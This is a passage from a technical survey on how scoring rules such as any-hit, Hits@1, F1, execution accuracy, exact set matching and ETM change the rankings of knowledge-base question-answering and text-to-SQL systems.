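The comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.4 isn't quite fair, because reasoning raised the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's score by 9.2 points. Low scores come mainly from missing knowledge. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6's score without reasoning rose from 34.6% to 84.7%.

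Replacing the judge with word overlap reverses some of these rankings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite leads GPT-5.4 by 3.6 points with the judge but trails it by 5.8 under the overlap rule, which counts a match only when the overlap score is above 0.5. This is probably because Flash Lite adds unrequested details to almost every flat list, and the extra words lower the overlap score even when the main name is right.

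### Correct answers missing from the reference set

The main objection to set metrics is that they penalise correct answers that are missing from the reference. If a system names all four reference entities and a fifth that is correct but unlisted, its F1 falls to 0.89 and it fails whole-set match. A system that names only the four listed entities gets full marks on both.

The error is unlikely to affect all systems equally, so it could reverse a ranking. A system that queries Freebase has the same gaps as Freebase, so it tends to agree with the reference. A language model that answers from memory may lose credit for adding a correct entity that Freebase lacks.

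If a knowledge-base question is taken to be about the contents of the knowledge base, the knowledge base's own list of answers is complete by definition. This interpretation justifies using set metrics to compare systems that only read Freebase, but it doesn't justify marking a model's true answer wrong because Freebase lacks it. It also doesn't fix errors caused by a faulty reference query.

Careful question writing reduces the problem. ListQA's questions state time limits and categories, which leaves less room for unlisted answers, and each question links to its source page so that others can correct it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's audit found errors in 1.7% of 481 questions, but it checked completeness only against the table behind each question, so it couldn't detect items that the table had left out.

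An unlisted correct answer also lowers F1 less as the reference list grows. It reduces an otherwise perfect F1 to 0.67 if the reference has one entity, but only to 0.98 if it has twenty. Whole-set match falls to zero in both cases. Recall doesn't fall, so publishing precision and recall separately helps to locate the problem. If a system has high recall but low precision, people can check a sample of its surplus answers to see whether they are wrong or merely unlisted.

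## How the metric changed the order of knowledge-base question answering systems

Most tables that compare fine-tuned and prompted systems on WebQSP and CWQ use scores copied from earlier papers, so a change in ranking could come from the metric, different test questions or a faulty rerun. Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running the fine-tuned system RoG themselves and scoring both its outputs and SubgraphRAG's with the same metrics.

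### The same outputs under four metrics

RoG uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The two versions of SubgraphRAG in the table use Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and no further training. "Joint" means RoG was trained on both benchmarks together, and "separate" means it was trained only on the one being tested. Li and colleagues left out questions whose answers are missing from the knowledge base. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of 1,559 questions for WebQSP and 2,848 for CWQ.

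| Benchmark | System | Any-hit | First-answer Hits@1 | Macro-F1 | Truth-grounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG, joint | 88.90 | 82.62 | 72.01 | 76.13 |
| WebQSP | RoG, separate | 84.03 | 77.61 | 67.94 | 72.79 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG, 8B | 88.58 | 84.80 | 72.10 | 82.42 |
| WebQSP | SubgraphRAG, 70B | 87.88 | 85.89 | 75.97 | 85.57 |
| CWQ | RoG, joint | 66.22 | 61.17 | 58.61 | 55.15 |
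| CWQ | RoG, separate | 64.64 | 60.64 | 57.69 | 54.51 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG, 8B | 65.80 | 59.69 | 54.76 | 62.89 |
| CWQ | SubgraphRAG, 70B | 68.43 | 65.52 | 61.49 | 67.62 |

On WebQSP, the jointly trained RoG beats both versions of SubgraphRAG under any-hit but loses to both under the other three metrics. Its any-hit lead over the 8B version is only five questions, which is too small to be significant by McNemar's test even if the systems agree on every other question. Its 16-question lead over the 70B version would be significant only if the two systems disagreed on fewer than about 60 questions, which is unlikely for such different systems.

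The 70B version's lead of 51 questions under first-answer Hits@1 is statistically significant. The two systems made 491 errors in total, so they disagreed on at most 491 questions, and McNemar's χ² is at least 50² / 491 = 5.1, above the threshold of 3.84. The 8B version's lead of 34 questions is less certain, because it is significant only if the systems disagreed on fewer than 284 questions. The 70B version is roughly tied with its competitor under any-hit but clearly ahead under first-answer Hits@1.

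Macro-F1 and the truth-grounded score give fractional marks. On a scale from 0 to 1, fractional marks can't vary more than all-or-nothing marks with the same average, so the standard error formula for all-or-nothing marks gives an upper limit on the noise. The macro-F1 gap between RoG and the 70B version is 4.0 points, which exceeds the limit of about 3.1 points at the 95% level. The truth-grounded gaps of 6.3 and 9.4 points are well above the noise.

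The clearest reversal is on CWQ. The jointly trained RoG leads the 8B version of SubgraphRAG by 3.9 points on macro-F1 but trails it by 7.7 on the truth-grounded score. Both gaps exceed the noise limit of about 2.6 points, though the true limit is somewhat larger because some CWQ questions are related. Li and colleagues credit SubgraphRAG's high truth-grounded scores to a prompt that encourages the model to base its answers on the retrieved triples. Neither order is an error, since the two metrics weight omissions and wrong answers differently.

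### Why any-hit helps some systems more than others

Subtracting first-answer Hits@1 from any-hit gives the share of questions on which a system's first answer is wrong but a later one is right. On WebQSP this share is 6.3% for the jointly trained RoG, 3.8% for the 8B version of SubgraphRAG and 2.0% for the 70B version, so any-hit favours RoG.

On CWQ, the share of questions where the first answer is wrong but a later one is right is 6.1% for the 8B version and 4.0% for the separately trained RoG, so any-hit favours the prompted 8B version. It leads RoG by 1.2 points under any-hit and trails by about 1 point under first-answer Hits@1. Both gaps are probably noise, but they show that any-hit helps whichever system more often needs a later answer to get one right, which isn't always the fine-tuned one.

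Long reference lists make such late hits easier. *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) gives an average of 10.20 correct answers per test question on WebQSP and 1.89 on CWQ. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the 8B model random triples instead of the ones SubgraphRAG's retriever selects. On the WebQSP subset, the model still scored 60.7% on any-hit, but only 38% on macro-F1. The random triples sometimes contained an answer, and without those triples any-hit fell to 33.0%.

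### Test questions in the training data

RoG's any-hit lead on WebQSP also depends on the overlap, described earlier, between WebQSP's test questions and CWQ's training set. Separate training lowers RoG's WebQSP scores by 4.9 points under any-hit and 5.0 under first-answer Hits@1. RoG then trails both versions of SubgraphRAG on every metric in the table, so the WebQSP reversal disappears.

This leakage, perhaps together with the extra training data, raised RoG's scores under both metrics by about the same amount, so it doesn't explain why the metrics rank the systems differently. But it brought RoG close enough to SubgraphRAG that changing the metric changed their order. On CWQ, separate training lowered RoG's score by only 1.6 points under any-hit and 0.5 under first-answer Hits@1.

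SubgraphRAG also relies on benchmark training, because its retriever was trained on the benchmark's questions. When Li and colleagues trained the retriever on WebQSP and tested it on CWQ, the 8B version's any-hit score fell from 65.8% to 55.1%, well below RoG's. Much of a prompted model's score can therefore depend on a trained component earlier in the system.

### Recalculating RoG's published scores

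When Xu and colleagues reran RoG with the first-answer rule, it scored 79.5% on WebQSP and 56.7% on CWQ, compared with the published 85.7% and 62.6%. The table shows both sets of scores beside those of three systems that Xu and colleagues also list under Hits@1.

| System | Kind | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) | Metric behind the WebQSP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, as published | Fine-tuned | 85.7 | 62.6 | Any-hit |
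| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 | Prompted | 82.6 | 67.6 | Probably any-hit |
| DecAF | Fine-tuned | 82.1 | not listed | Hits@1 |
| Pangu | Fine-tuned | 79.6 | 62.2 | Answer-set F1 |
| RoG, rerun | Fine-tuned | 79.5 | 56.7 | First-answer Hits@1 |

The correction moves RoG from first to last among the four systems on WebQSP, but only DecAF's score is directly comparable with RoG's. *DecAF* (2022) describes a system that combines the results of generating direct answers and database queries, and it reports Hits@1 separately from F1. RoG led DecAF by 3.6 points with its published score and trails by 2.6 with the corrected one. That deficit is close to the largest gap that noise could explain in an unpaired comparison, so a paired test would be needed to settle the order.

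According to Li and colleagues, Think-on-Graph's 82.6% is an any-hit score, although its developers call it Hits@1. If so, the fair comparison is with RoG's published 85.7%, which puts RoG 3.1 points ahead. Comparing 82.6% with RoG's corrected 79.5% puts RoG 3.1 points behind, but this mixes an any-hit score with a first-answer score. Think-on-Graph's first-answer score could be anything up to 82.6%, and RoG would still lead if that score were below 79.5%. Leakage also affects the comparison, since the separately trained RoG scores 82.2% under any-hit on the full WebQSP test, almost level with Think-on-Graph.

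The Pangu row has a different problem, because its scores are F1 scores from *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022). Pangu uses a fine-tuned language model to choose between candidate queries. Its 79.6% is for WebQSP, so the 0.1-point gap between Pangu and the corrected RoG on that benchmark means nothing. The 62.2% is for GraphQ, another Freebase benchmark. The paper has no CWQ results, so Xu and colleagues seem to have copied the GraphQ score into the wrong column.

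The rerun could explain part of RoG's drop, but the change of scoring rule can account for most of it. When Li and colleagues scored the same RoG outputs under both rules, first-answer Hits@1 was 6.3 points lower than any-hit on their WebQSP subset and 5.1 points lower on their CWQ subset. Xu and colleagues found drops of 6.2 and 5.9 points.

Some comparisons hold even when systems are scored under different rules. Xu and colleagues' own system, READS, scores 84.0% on WebQSP and 80.2% on CWQ under the first-answer rule. Think-on-Graph scores lower even under the more lenient any-hit rule, so READS's lead on these figures doesn't depend on lenient scoring.

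READS's F1 scores need more caution. Xu and colleagues call them macro-F1, but they average precision and recall over all questions and then take the harmonic mean, whereas the usual method averages the F1 scores of individual questions. If a system has precision 1 and recall 0.2 on one question and the reverse on another, its F1 is 0.33 on each, so the usual macro-F1 is 0.33. Xu and colleagues' method gives 0.60, because average precision and average recall are both 0.6. Their method never gives a lower score than the usual one. READS's F1 of 84.5% on WebQSP is 3.5 points above the next-best system, KG-Agent, and some of that lead may come from the formula.

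### Think-on-Graph's best results on six of nine datasets

Think-on-Graph prompts a language model to explore a knowledge base step by step, choosing which relations and entities to follow. Sun and colleagues reported that with GPT-4 it had the best overall results on six of nine datasets, without training. The table compares the better of its two versions with the best earlier fine-tuned system on those six datasets.

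| Dataset | Best fine-tuned score (%) | Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.1 | 82.6 | 0.5 |
| GrailQA | 75.4 | 81.4 | 6.0 |
| QALD-10 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 9.3 |
| WebQuestions | 56.3 | 57.9 | 1.6 |
| Zero-Shot RE | 74.6 | 88.3 | 13.7 |
| Creak | 88.2 | 95.6 | 7.4 |

Think-on-Graph's 6.0-point lead over Pangu on GrailQA depends on comparing scores from different metrics. Pangu's 75.4% is exact match on logical forms, which can't be applied to Think-on-Graph because that system writes no query of its own. Pangu's F1 over answer sets on the same test is 81.7%, above Think-on-Graph's 81.4%. Pangu's any-hit score must be at least as high as its F1, because a question scores 0 on both metrics if Pangu returns no correct answer, and otherwise scores 1 on any-hit and at most 1 on F1. If Think-on-Graph's 81.4% is an any-hit score, it therefore trails Pangu by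 at least 0.3 points on that metric.

That deficit is too small to show that Pangu is better. Sun and colleagues tested Think-on-Graph on 1,000 randomly chosen GrailQA questions to save money, so its score is uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction. Pangu's score comes from the full test set, which has 13,231 questions according to *Beyond I.I.D.* But the claim of a best result on GrailQA depends on the metric.

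All four fine-tuned systems in Sun and colleagues' GrailQA table have the same problem. It affects DecAF most, because DecAF can answer a question correctly without producing the right query. DecAF scores 68.4% on logical-form exact match and 78.7% on F1. The cheaper version of Think-on-Graph, which uses ChatGPT, scores 68.7%, which is 0.3 points above DecAF's exact match score and 10.0 points below its F1.

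Think-on-Graph's lead on WebQSP is also doubtful. It is about eight questions out of 1,639, well within the noise, and it comes from comparing DecAF's Hits@1 with what is probably an any-hit score for Think-on-Graph. DecAF's any-hit score would be higher than Think-on-Graph's if DecAF ranked a correct answer below a wrong first one on 0.6% of questions. That share was between 2% and 8% for the systems that Li and colleagues scored under both rules.

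On WebQuestions, the 1.6-point lead is within the sampling error of an unpaired comparison on 2,032 questions. The fine-tuned score comes from FiE, an open-domain system. Researchers usually score such systems with strict string matching, which would put FiE at a further disadvantage.

The other three leads exceed sampling noise. The lead on Creak is the least likely to depend on answer matching because the answers are only true or false. The lead on Zero-Shot RE is the largest, but the fine-tuned scores come from a public leaderboard, and a more lenient rule for Think-on-Graph could still explain part of it. On QALD-10, Sun and colleagues label the metric "Acc" instead of "EM" and don't say how the earlier system's accuracy was calculated. A consistent metric would remove GrailQA from the six leads and leave WebQSP and WebQuestions undecided.

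A smaller mistake has spread to later papers. Sun and colleagues report GPT-4 scores of 67.6% and 69.5% on CWQ for the two versions of Think-on-Graph, but assign them to opposite versions in different tables. Later papers cite one or the other as the Think-on-Graph score, a difference of about two points that comes from neither the system nor the metric.

### Fuzzy matching in the 2023 ChatGPT study

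Tan and colleagues compared language models answering from memory with the best published scores of traditional systems on eight datasets. They used a more lenient matching method for the language models, which works in four steps:

1. Parse the output and collect its noun and verb phrases as candidate answers.
2. Add aliases from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, to each reference answer.
3. Accept the output if a candidate equals a reference answer or alias.
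4. Otherwise, use a multilingual BERT model to turn the phrases into vectors, and accept the output if the highest cosine similarity between a candidate and a reference reaches 0.78.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The last step doesn't apply to numbers, dates or yes/no answers, where a near match is usually wrong.

To choose the threshold, Tan and colleagues manually marked six models' answers to 3,000 questions and looked for the value that produced the fewest errors of both kinds. A threshold of 0.78 reduced the average error rate from 3.89% to 2.71%. They found that accuracy changed little above 0.7. The similarity step therefore can't account for most of ChatGPT's 10.6-point lead on WebQSP, where it scored 83.7% and the best fine-tuned system scored 73.1%.

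The phrase collection is probably the more important source of leniency, because it lets any phrase in a long answer earn credit. Traditional systems were not scored this way, since their scores came from a leaderboard and the papers behind it. The manual check supports using the method to score ChatGPT, but it doesn't make ChatGPT's scores comparable with those produced by another rule.

Sun and colleagues got 63.3% for ChatGPT on WebQSP without a knowledge base, 20 points less than Tan and colleagues. That score would put ChatGPT almost 10 points behind the same fine-tuned system. The metric's effect can't be separated from other differences here, since the prompts differed and Sun and colleagues used only the test questions. Tan and colleagues used 4,700 of the 4,737 questions in the whole dataset, including those that fine-tuned systems normally train on. On GrailQA, Tan and colleagues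 used 6,763 questions, the size of the validation set in *Beyond I.I.D*, while the fine-tuned score came from the leaderboard.

The choice of comparison system mattered at least as much. DecAF already had a Hits@1 of 82.1% on WebQSP, and comparing against it would have cut ChatGPT's lead to 1.6 points. On GraphQ, Tan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's 53.1% with a fine-tuned model's F1 of 31.8%. ChatGPT would have been 9 points behind Pangu, which had an F1 of 62.2% on a slightly smaller version of the dataset. GPT-4 would still have led DecAF by 8.4 points and Pangu by 1.0.

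### Wrong answers in the reference sets

Even a consistent metric can score answers wrongly when the reference answers contain errors. Zhang and colleagues manually checked more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 datasets to see whether the reference answer was factually correct and whether the question was clear and suitable. The intervals in the table assume that each sample is random.

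| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct (%) | Approximate 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0 | 42–62 |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3 | 44–55 |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0 | 18–42 |

Some reference answers don't fit the question, such as WebQSP's answer of 2005 to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are outdated, such as the one naming Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some answer lists are incomplete, and some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do with children in Atlanta today. The rates depend on how strictly the checkers judged such cases. Zhang and colleagues were also proposing a replacement benchmark, which gave them a reason to look hard for faults.

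RoG and SubgraphRAG score between 82% and 92% under any-hit on the full WebQSP test, far above the 52% of pairs judged correct. This is possible partly because an incomplete reference can still produce a hit, and partly because these systems read Freebase, so they can reproduce its outdated facts and get credit for them.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a CWQ question about the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies baseball team. The reference answer is Bright House Field, an old name that was still in Freebase. Think-on-Graph found that name there and matched the reference. ChatGPT without a knowledge base answered Spectrum Field, which didn't match, although Sun and colleagues list it as the actual answer. A metric can therefore score a system with an outdated answer above one with a newer answer.

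Switching Think-on-Graph from Freebase to Wikidata lowered its WebQSP score with ChatGPT from 76.2% to 68.6%. Sun and colleagues point out that the benchmark was built on Freebase and that Wikidata's size makes it harder to search. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes, so some of the 7.6-point loss may come from correct answers that were marked wrong.

Reference errors are more likely to distort comparisons between Freebase systems and models answering from memory than comparisons between two Freebase systems. RoG and SubgraphRAG both use Freebase, so many of the errors affect both. RoG's answering model also has the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's reference answers, including the wrong ones. No one can reliably calculate the size of this advantage without corrected references for the full test sets.

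### Mixed labels in 2026

Some papers have reported scores under the two rules separately for years. *GNN-RAG* (2024) describes a system that uses a graph neural network, a model designed for networks of linked items, to find evidence for a fine-tuned language model. On WebQSP, the system scores 85.7% on any-hit and 80.6% on Hits@1. Adding a second retrieval method raised any-hit by 5.0 points but Hits@1 by only 2.2, so reporting only any-hit would have made the improvement look more than twice as large.

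*S-Path-RAG* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to repeat this confusion. It defines Hits@1 as the share of questions whose top prediction is correct. Under that heading it lists GNN-RAG at 80.6% and Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 at 82.6% on WebQSP, which puts the prompted system 2.0 points ahead. But 80.6% is GNN-RAG's first-answer score, while Think-on-Graph's is probably any-hit. If so, GNN-RAG leads by 3.1 points when both are scored by any-hit.

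Fu and colleagues write that they reimplemented every system under consistent conditions. But their Hits@1 scores for GNN-RAG and Think-on-Graph match the earlier published figures to the decimal, so they probably copied those figures.

The F1 scores that Fu and colleagues list can't settle the order either. Sun and colleagues used only Hits@1, so the F1 scores for Think-on-Graph must come from somewhere else. For all three language models that Fu and colleagues list with Think-on-Graph, F1 is 92% of Hits@1 on WebQSP and 90% on CWQ, after rounding. Measured scores would be very unlikely to keep the same ratios across three models. The F1 scores look like estimates calculated from the Hits@1 scores. If so, any error in labeling those scores as Hits@1 also affects the F1 estimates.

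## Execution-based matching of database queries

A scoring program can check a text-to-SQL system's database query against a reference query by comparing either the results they return or the queries themselves. In one comparison on Spider, a widely used benchmark, every prompted system ranked above the fine-tuned system RESDSQL when the program compared results and below it when the program compared the queries.

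Spider has 8,659 training questions, 1,034 development questions and 2,147 test questions about 200 databases, according to *Every Step Counts* (2026). Systems are tested on databases they did not see in training. BIRD is a later and harder benchmark, with 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Its databases are much larger, and its questions depend more on the values stored in them. BIRD's test set is secret, so most studies use the 1,534 development questions or an official selection of 500 called Mini-Dev.

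### Execution accuracy

Execution accuracy is the main metric on both leaderboards. A program runs the reference query and the system's query on the same database and compares the two tables that come back. If *P*ᵢ is the system's query for question *i*, *R*ᵢ the reference query and *D*ᵢ the benchmark's database, then

execution accuracy = the average over all *i* of **1**[*P*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ) = *R*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ)]

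A query that crashes or runs past the time limit scores 0. BIRD's official procedure compares results as unordered sets of rows, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes, so it ignores repeated rows and row order, even when the question asks for a list from heaviest to lightest. Column order still counts, so a result with surnames before first names doesn't match one with first names before surnames. Spider's original rule is stricter about rows.

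Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, show how a wrong query can get credit. The first of these queries lists the names of all dogs, and the second lists only dogs under ten:

- `SELECT name FROM dogs`
- `SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 10`

When a question asks for all dogs, a system that selects only dogs under ten still gets full credit if the database contains no dog aged ten or over. Empty results cause the same problem. One of Spider's reference queries looks for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, with the larger number first by mistake. It returns nothing, so a wrong query that also returns nothing gets full credit.

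### Exact set matching

Exact set matching (ESM), which Spider also introduced, compares the queries without running them:

1. Split each query into clauses, such as the columns to return, the filters and the sorting.
2. Treat the parts of each clause as a set, so that their order doesn't matter.
3. Accept the system's query only if every clause matches.

ESM accepts `age < 10 AND weight > 5` when the reference has the same two conditions in reverse order. A plain comparison of the query strings would reject it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) calls that plain comparison exact match, but other papers use the same name for ESM.

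ESM still rejects many queries that get the same result in a different way. To find the weight of the heaviest dog, a query can take the maximum with `SELECT MAX(weight) FROM dogs`. It can also sort the weights from high to low and keep only the first row with `ORDER BY weight DESC LIMIT 1`. ESM treats the two queries as different because their clauses don't match.

ESM can also accept wrong queries, because Spider's official script skips parts of the query. It doesn't check join conditions, which determine how rows from two tables are paired, so a query that compares a dog's breed code with breed names passes even when the reference compares it with breed codes. The script also ignores the number after `LIMIT`, so a query for the latest date matches one for the two latest dates. In the setting that most Spider papers use, it doesn't check constants either, so `age < 10` matches `age < 3`.

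| Reference | System's query | Same meaning? | Execution accuracy | ESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dog names | Names of dogs under ten | No | Accepted if no dog is ten or older | Rejected |
| `MAX(weight)` | Sort by weight, `LIMIT 1` | Yes, unless the table is empty | Accepted | Rejected |
| Latest date, `LIMIT 1` | Latest dates, `LIMIT 2` | No | Usually rejected | Accepted |
| Join on matching breed codes | Join of breed code with breed name | No | Usually rejected | Accepted |

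### Test suites of altered databases

One remedy for lucky matches is to run the queries on more than one database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate a set of databases for each reference query:

1. Make "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one detail at a time, such as a number, a column or a comparison sign. There are 94 per query on average.
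2. Fill the tables with random values that respect the column types and the links between tables. Add values from the reference query and close variants of them.
3. Keep a random database if it exposes a neighbour that none of the databases kept so far exposes, by giving it a different result from the reference.
4. Accept a system's query only if it returns the same result as the reference on every database in the set.

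In the dog example, some random ages would almost certainly be ten or more, so the two queries would return different names. Spider's own databases did not distinguish about 5% of the neighbours from the reference queries. With a thousand random databases for each set of tables, less than 1% remained undetected, and on average 42 of these databases were enough for one query. Running the reference queries took longer, at 75 minutes instead of just over one.

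Zhong and colleagues used these test suites to check the scores of 21 systems on Spider's development set. Running the queries on only the original database gave undeserved credit on 6.5% of questions on average and 9.0% at most. Yet it ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the test suites did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98. The official ESM script's tau was only 0.40, mostly because of a programming oversight that left join conditions unchecked. Correcting it raised the tau to 0.91.

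These results date from 2020, before prompted language models reached the top of the leaderboard. The 21 systems were probably more alike than today's are, so their error rates would have been fairly similar.

### Prompted and fine-tuned systems on Spider

Ascoli and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer systems. C3 prompts ChatGPT without worked examples, and DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL prompt GPT-4. DAIL-SQL also adds similar questions from Spider's training set to the prompt. RESDSQL (with the add-on NatSQL), RASAT (with the add-on PICARD) and CodeS are fine-tuned. SuperSQL combines components from both kinds of system, but the results tables group it with the prompted ones. These are the scores on Spider's evaluation set. The last column is Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), the metric Ascoli and colleagues propose.

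| System | Kind | Execution accuracy (%) | ESM (%) | ETM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSQL | Hybrid | 85.3 | 65.5 | 70.4 |
| CodeS | Fine-tuned | 83.0 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| DAIL-SQL | Prompted | 82.2 | 66.1 | 68.1 |
| DIN-SQL | Prompted | 81.6 | 60.7 | 64.8 |
| C3 | Prompted | 79.5 | 43.9 | 58.5 |
| RESDSQL + NatSQL | Fine-tuned | 78.4 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| RASAT + PICARD | Fine-tuned | 77.9 | 69.3 | 69.6 |

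C3 beats RESDSQL by 1.1 points on execution accuracy and loses by 27.0 on ESM. The first gap is about 24 questions out of 2,147 and could easily be chance, so the two systems are effectively tied on execution accuracy. The reversal is firmer for DAIL-SQL, which leads RESDSQL by 3.8 points on execution accuracy and trails it by 4.8 on ESM. Both gaps exceed the noise even in an unpaired comparison. The same is true of DIN-SQL and SuperSQL. Across all seven systems, the two metrics put 10 of the 21 pairs in opposite orders, for a Kendall's tau of 0.05, which means the two rankings are almost unrelated.

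The development set shows the same pattern. SuperSQL ranks first of eight systems on execution accuracy (86.1%) and fifth on ESM (72.1%). RESDSQL ranks fourth on execution accuracy (82.8%) and first on ESM (80.5%).

Ascoli and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Fine-tuned systems learn to write queries the way Spider's annotators did, which raises their ESM scores. The drops from execution accuracy to ESM support this explanation. Scores fall by 7 to 9 points for the three fine-tuned systems, by 16 for DAIL-SQL, which sees training examples in its prompt, and by 36 for C3, which sees none.

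### Enhanced Tree Matching

ETM tries to keep ESM's attention to the whole query without penalising style. A program parses each query into a tree that shows how its parts fit together. It then rewrites both trees into a standard form and accepts the system's query if the trees are identical. Nine preliminary rules deal with matters such as capital letters, column order and table nicknames. Another 26 rules cover deeper equivalences, and many apply only under a stated condition:

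- `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, equals `COUNT(dog_id)` if the column `dog_id` can never be empty.
- `SELECT DISTINCT name`, which removes repeats, equals `SELECT name` if no two rows can share a name.
- `MAX(weight)` equals sorting and keeping one row if the table has any rows.

For conditions like the first two, the program checks the schema, the formal description of the database's tables and columns. The schema can require that a column always have a value or that its values be unique. ETM also checks the join conditions, `LIMIT` values and uses of `DISTINCT` that ESM skips.

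Under the third rule, ETM accepts both ways of finding the heaviest dog. It rejects the query for dogs under ten when the reference query selects all dogs, regardless of the ages in the database.

C3 scores 14.6 points higher under ETM than under ESM but still comes last. CodeS comes first under ETM, SuperSQL and RESDSQL tie for second, and the three purely prompted systems take the bottom three places. ETM ranks 18 of the 20 untied pairs of systems in the same order as ESM, and 13 in the same order as execution accuracy. Most of the prompted systems' disadvantage under ESM therefore remains after the correction for style.

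According to Ascoli and colleagues, this is because execution accuracy gives prompted systems more undeserved credit. The table shows their error rates with the checks on constants and `DISTINCT` enabled.

| System | Wrong queries accepted by execution accuracy (%) | Right queries rejected by ESM (%) | Wrong queries accepted by ESM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 2.8 |
| DIN-SQL | 19.5 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
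| DAIL-SQL | 16.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| SuperSQL | 15.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| CodeS | 12.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| RESDSQL + NatSQL | 10.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| RASAT + PICARD | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

These percentages appear to be shares of all questions, because subtracting the first column from each system's execution accuracy gives roughly its ETM score. If ETM scores are treated as true accuracy, execution accuracy counts about 55% of C3's wrong answers as correct, compared with 34% of RESDSQL's. This difference is large enough to hide a 12-point gap between the two systems.

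Ascoli and colleagues report that ETM had an error rate of at most 0.1% on Spider and wrongly rejected up to 2.7% of queries on BIRD's development set. ESM is unusable on BIRD because it can't parse many of the queries, and no system scores above 10%. C3 leads RESDSQL on BIRD by 42.8% to 37.4% under execution accuracy but trails it by 22.6% to 25.4% under ETM. The ETM gap is within the noise of an unpaired comparison.

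### Right on this database or on every database?

ETM's very low error rates call for some caution because Ascoli and colleagues don't explain how they decided which queries were actually correct. They also developed ETM's rules by studying queries that these same systems produced and ESM misjudged, so the rules should fit those queries well.

Some of the rules can also match queries that return different results. The `MAX` rule assumes that the table has at least one row, which ETM normally can't verify from the schema. On an empty table, `MAX(weight)` returns one blank value and the sorting query returns no rows. The same rule equates `MIN` with an ascending sort. In SQLite, the database software that Spider uses, an ascending sort puts blank values first while `MIN` skips them, so the results differ if even one dog has no recorded weight.

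In the error analysis, execution accuracy never rejects a right query, for any system on either benchmark. This would be guaranteed if "right" means equivalent to the reference query, because equivalent queries return the same result on every database the schema permits, including the one used for the test. Under that definition, a query is wrong if its result would differ from the reference's on any permitted database.

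Someone might want such a strict standard because a query that returns the right answer today can fail when the data changes. If a shelter saves the query for dogs under ten as its list of all dogs, a dog will drop off the list on its tenth birthday. Even a user who only cares about today's data has reason to object to credit for a lucky match, because a similar error may return the wrong answer to the next question.

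But the standard also fails queries that rely on facts that always hold in the data but aren't declared in the schema. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball results with one column for whether team A won and two for the teams' scores. A query that checks whether A scored more points is right for every real game, but the connection isn't in the schema, so neither ETM nor a test suite with random scores can recognise it. Similarly, a column may always contain a value because the software that fills it requires one, even if the schema doesn't.

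Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that prompted systems often rely on assumptions that hold in the database at hand. They don't report how many of C3's undeserved marks came from accidents like the dogs' ages and how many came from facts that a sensible analyst would also rely on. If many came from such facts, C3's 23.0% overstates how often it was wrong in ways a user would notice.

The strict standard also assumes that the reference query is right. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. For each query that passed BIRD's execution test, a solver searched for a small database on which the query and the reference would return different results. Counting a query as correct only if the solver found no such database lowered the scores of ten systems by 10 to 14 points. CSC-SQL, a fine-tuned system, fell from first place to fourth.

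Klopfenstein and colleagues then examined 50 of the CSC-SQL queries for which the solver had found such a database. The system's query was wrong in only 26% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference should exclude two codes for normal results, but because of an error in its filter, it excludes only one. Both queries happen to return the same birth date on BIRD's database, so execution accuracy rightly counts the system's query as correct. A metric based on equivalence would count it as wrong, even though it is better than the reference.

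The same study found little sign that lucky matches favour prompted systems. The prompted Alpha-SQL lost 14.3 points and CSC-SQL lost 13.5. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, the solver found a database on which the accepted query and the reference query gave different results for 8 of GPT-5's 57 accepted queries and 16 of OmniSQL's 46. The solver could handle only about half of GPT-5's queries and 61% of OmniSQL's. OmniSQL had been trained on other text-to-SQL data. The counts are small, but they suggest that C3's high rate of undeserved credit may be a weakness of its older model and not of prompting in general.

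### FLEX: asking a language model whether the query answers the question

Another way to correct execution accuracy is to judge queries against the question. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this after running the generated and reference queries. If the results match, the model checks for signs that they matched by chance, such as an unnecessary filter or a failure to allow for ties. It isn't shown the results in this case, because seeing them match made it too likely to accept the query. If the results differ, the model is shown them and considers whether the difference is acceptable, whether the question has several valid readings and whether the reference is wrong.

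To test this, Kim and colleagues sampled 200 queries that two prompted systems had written for BIRD questions, 100 that returned the same result as the reference query and 100 that did not. Three SQL experts judged each query and settled disagreements by discussion. They rejected 21 of the queries with matching results and accepted 17 of those with different results. Execution accuracy thus matched the experts' verdicts on 81% of the queries (Cohen's kappa 0.62), while FLEX with GPT-4o matched them on 93.5% (kappa 0.87). The FLEX figures are probably a little high, because Kim and colleagues chose both the judge model and the information it receives by comparing results on the same 200 queries.

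FLEX needs the reference query even though it can overrule it. Without the reference, agreement with the experts fell to 64%.

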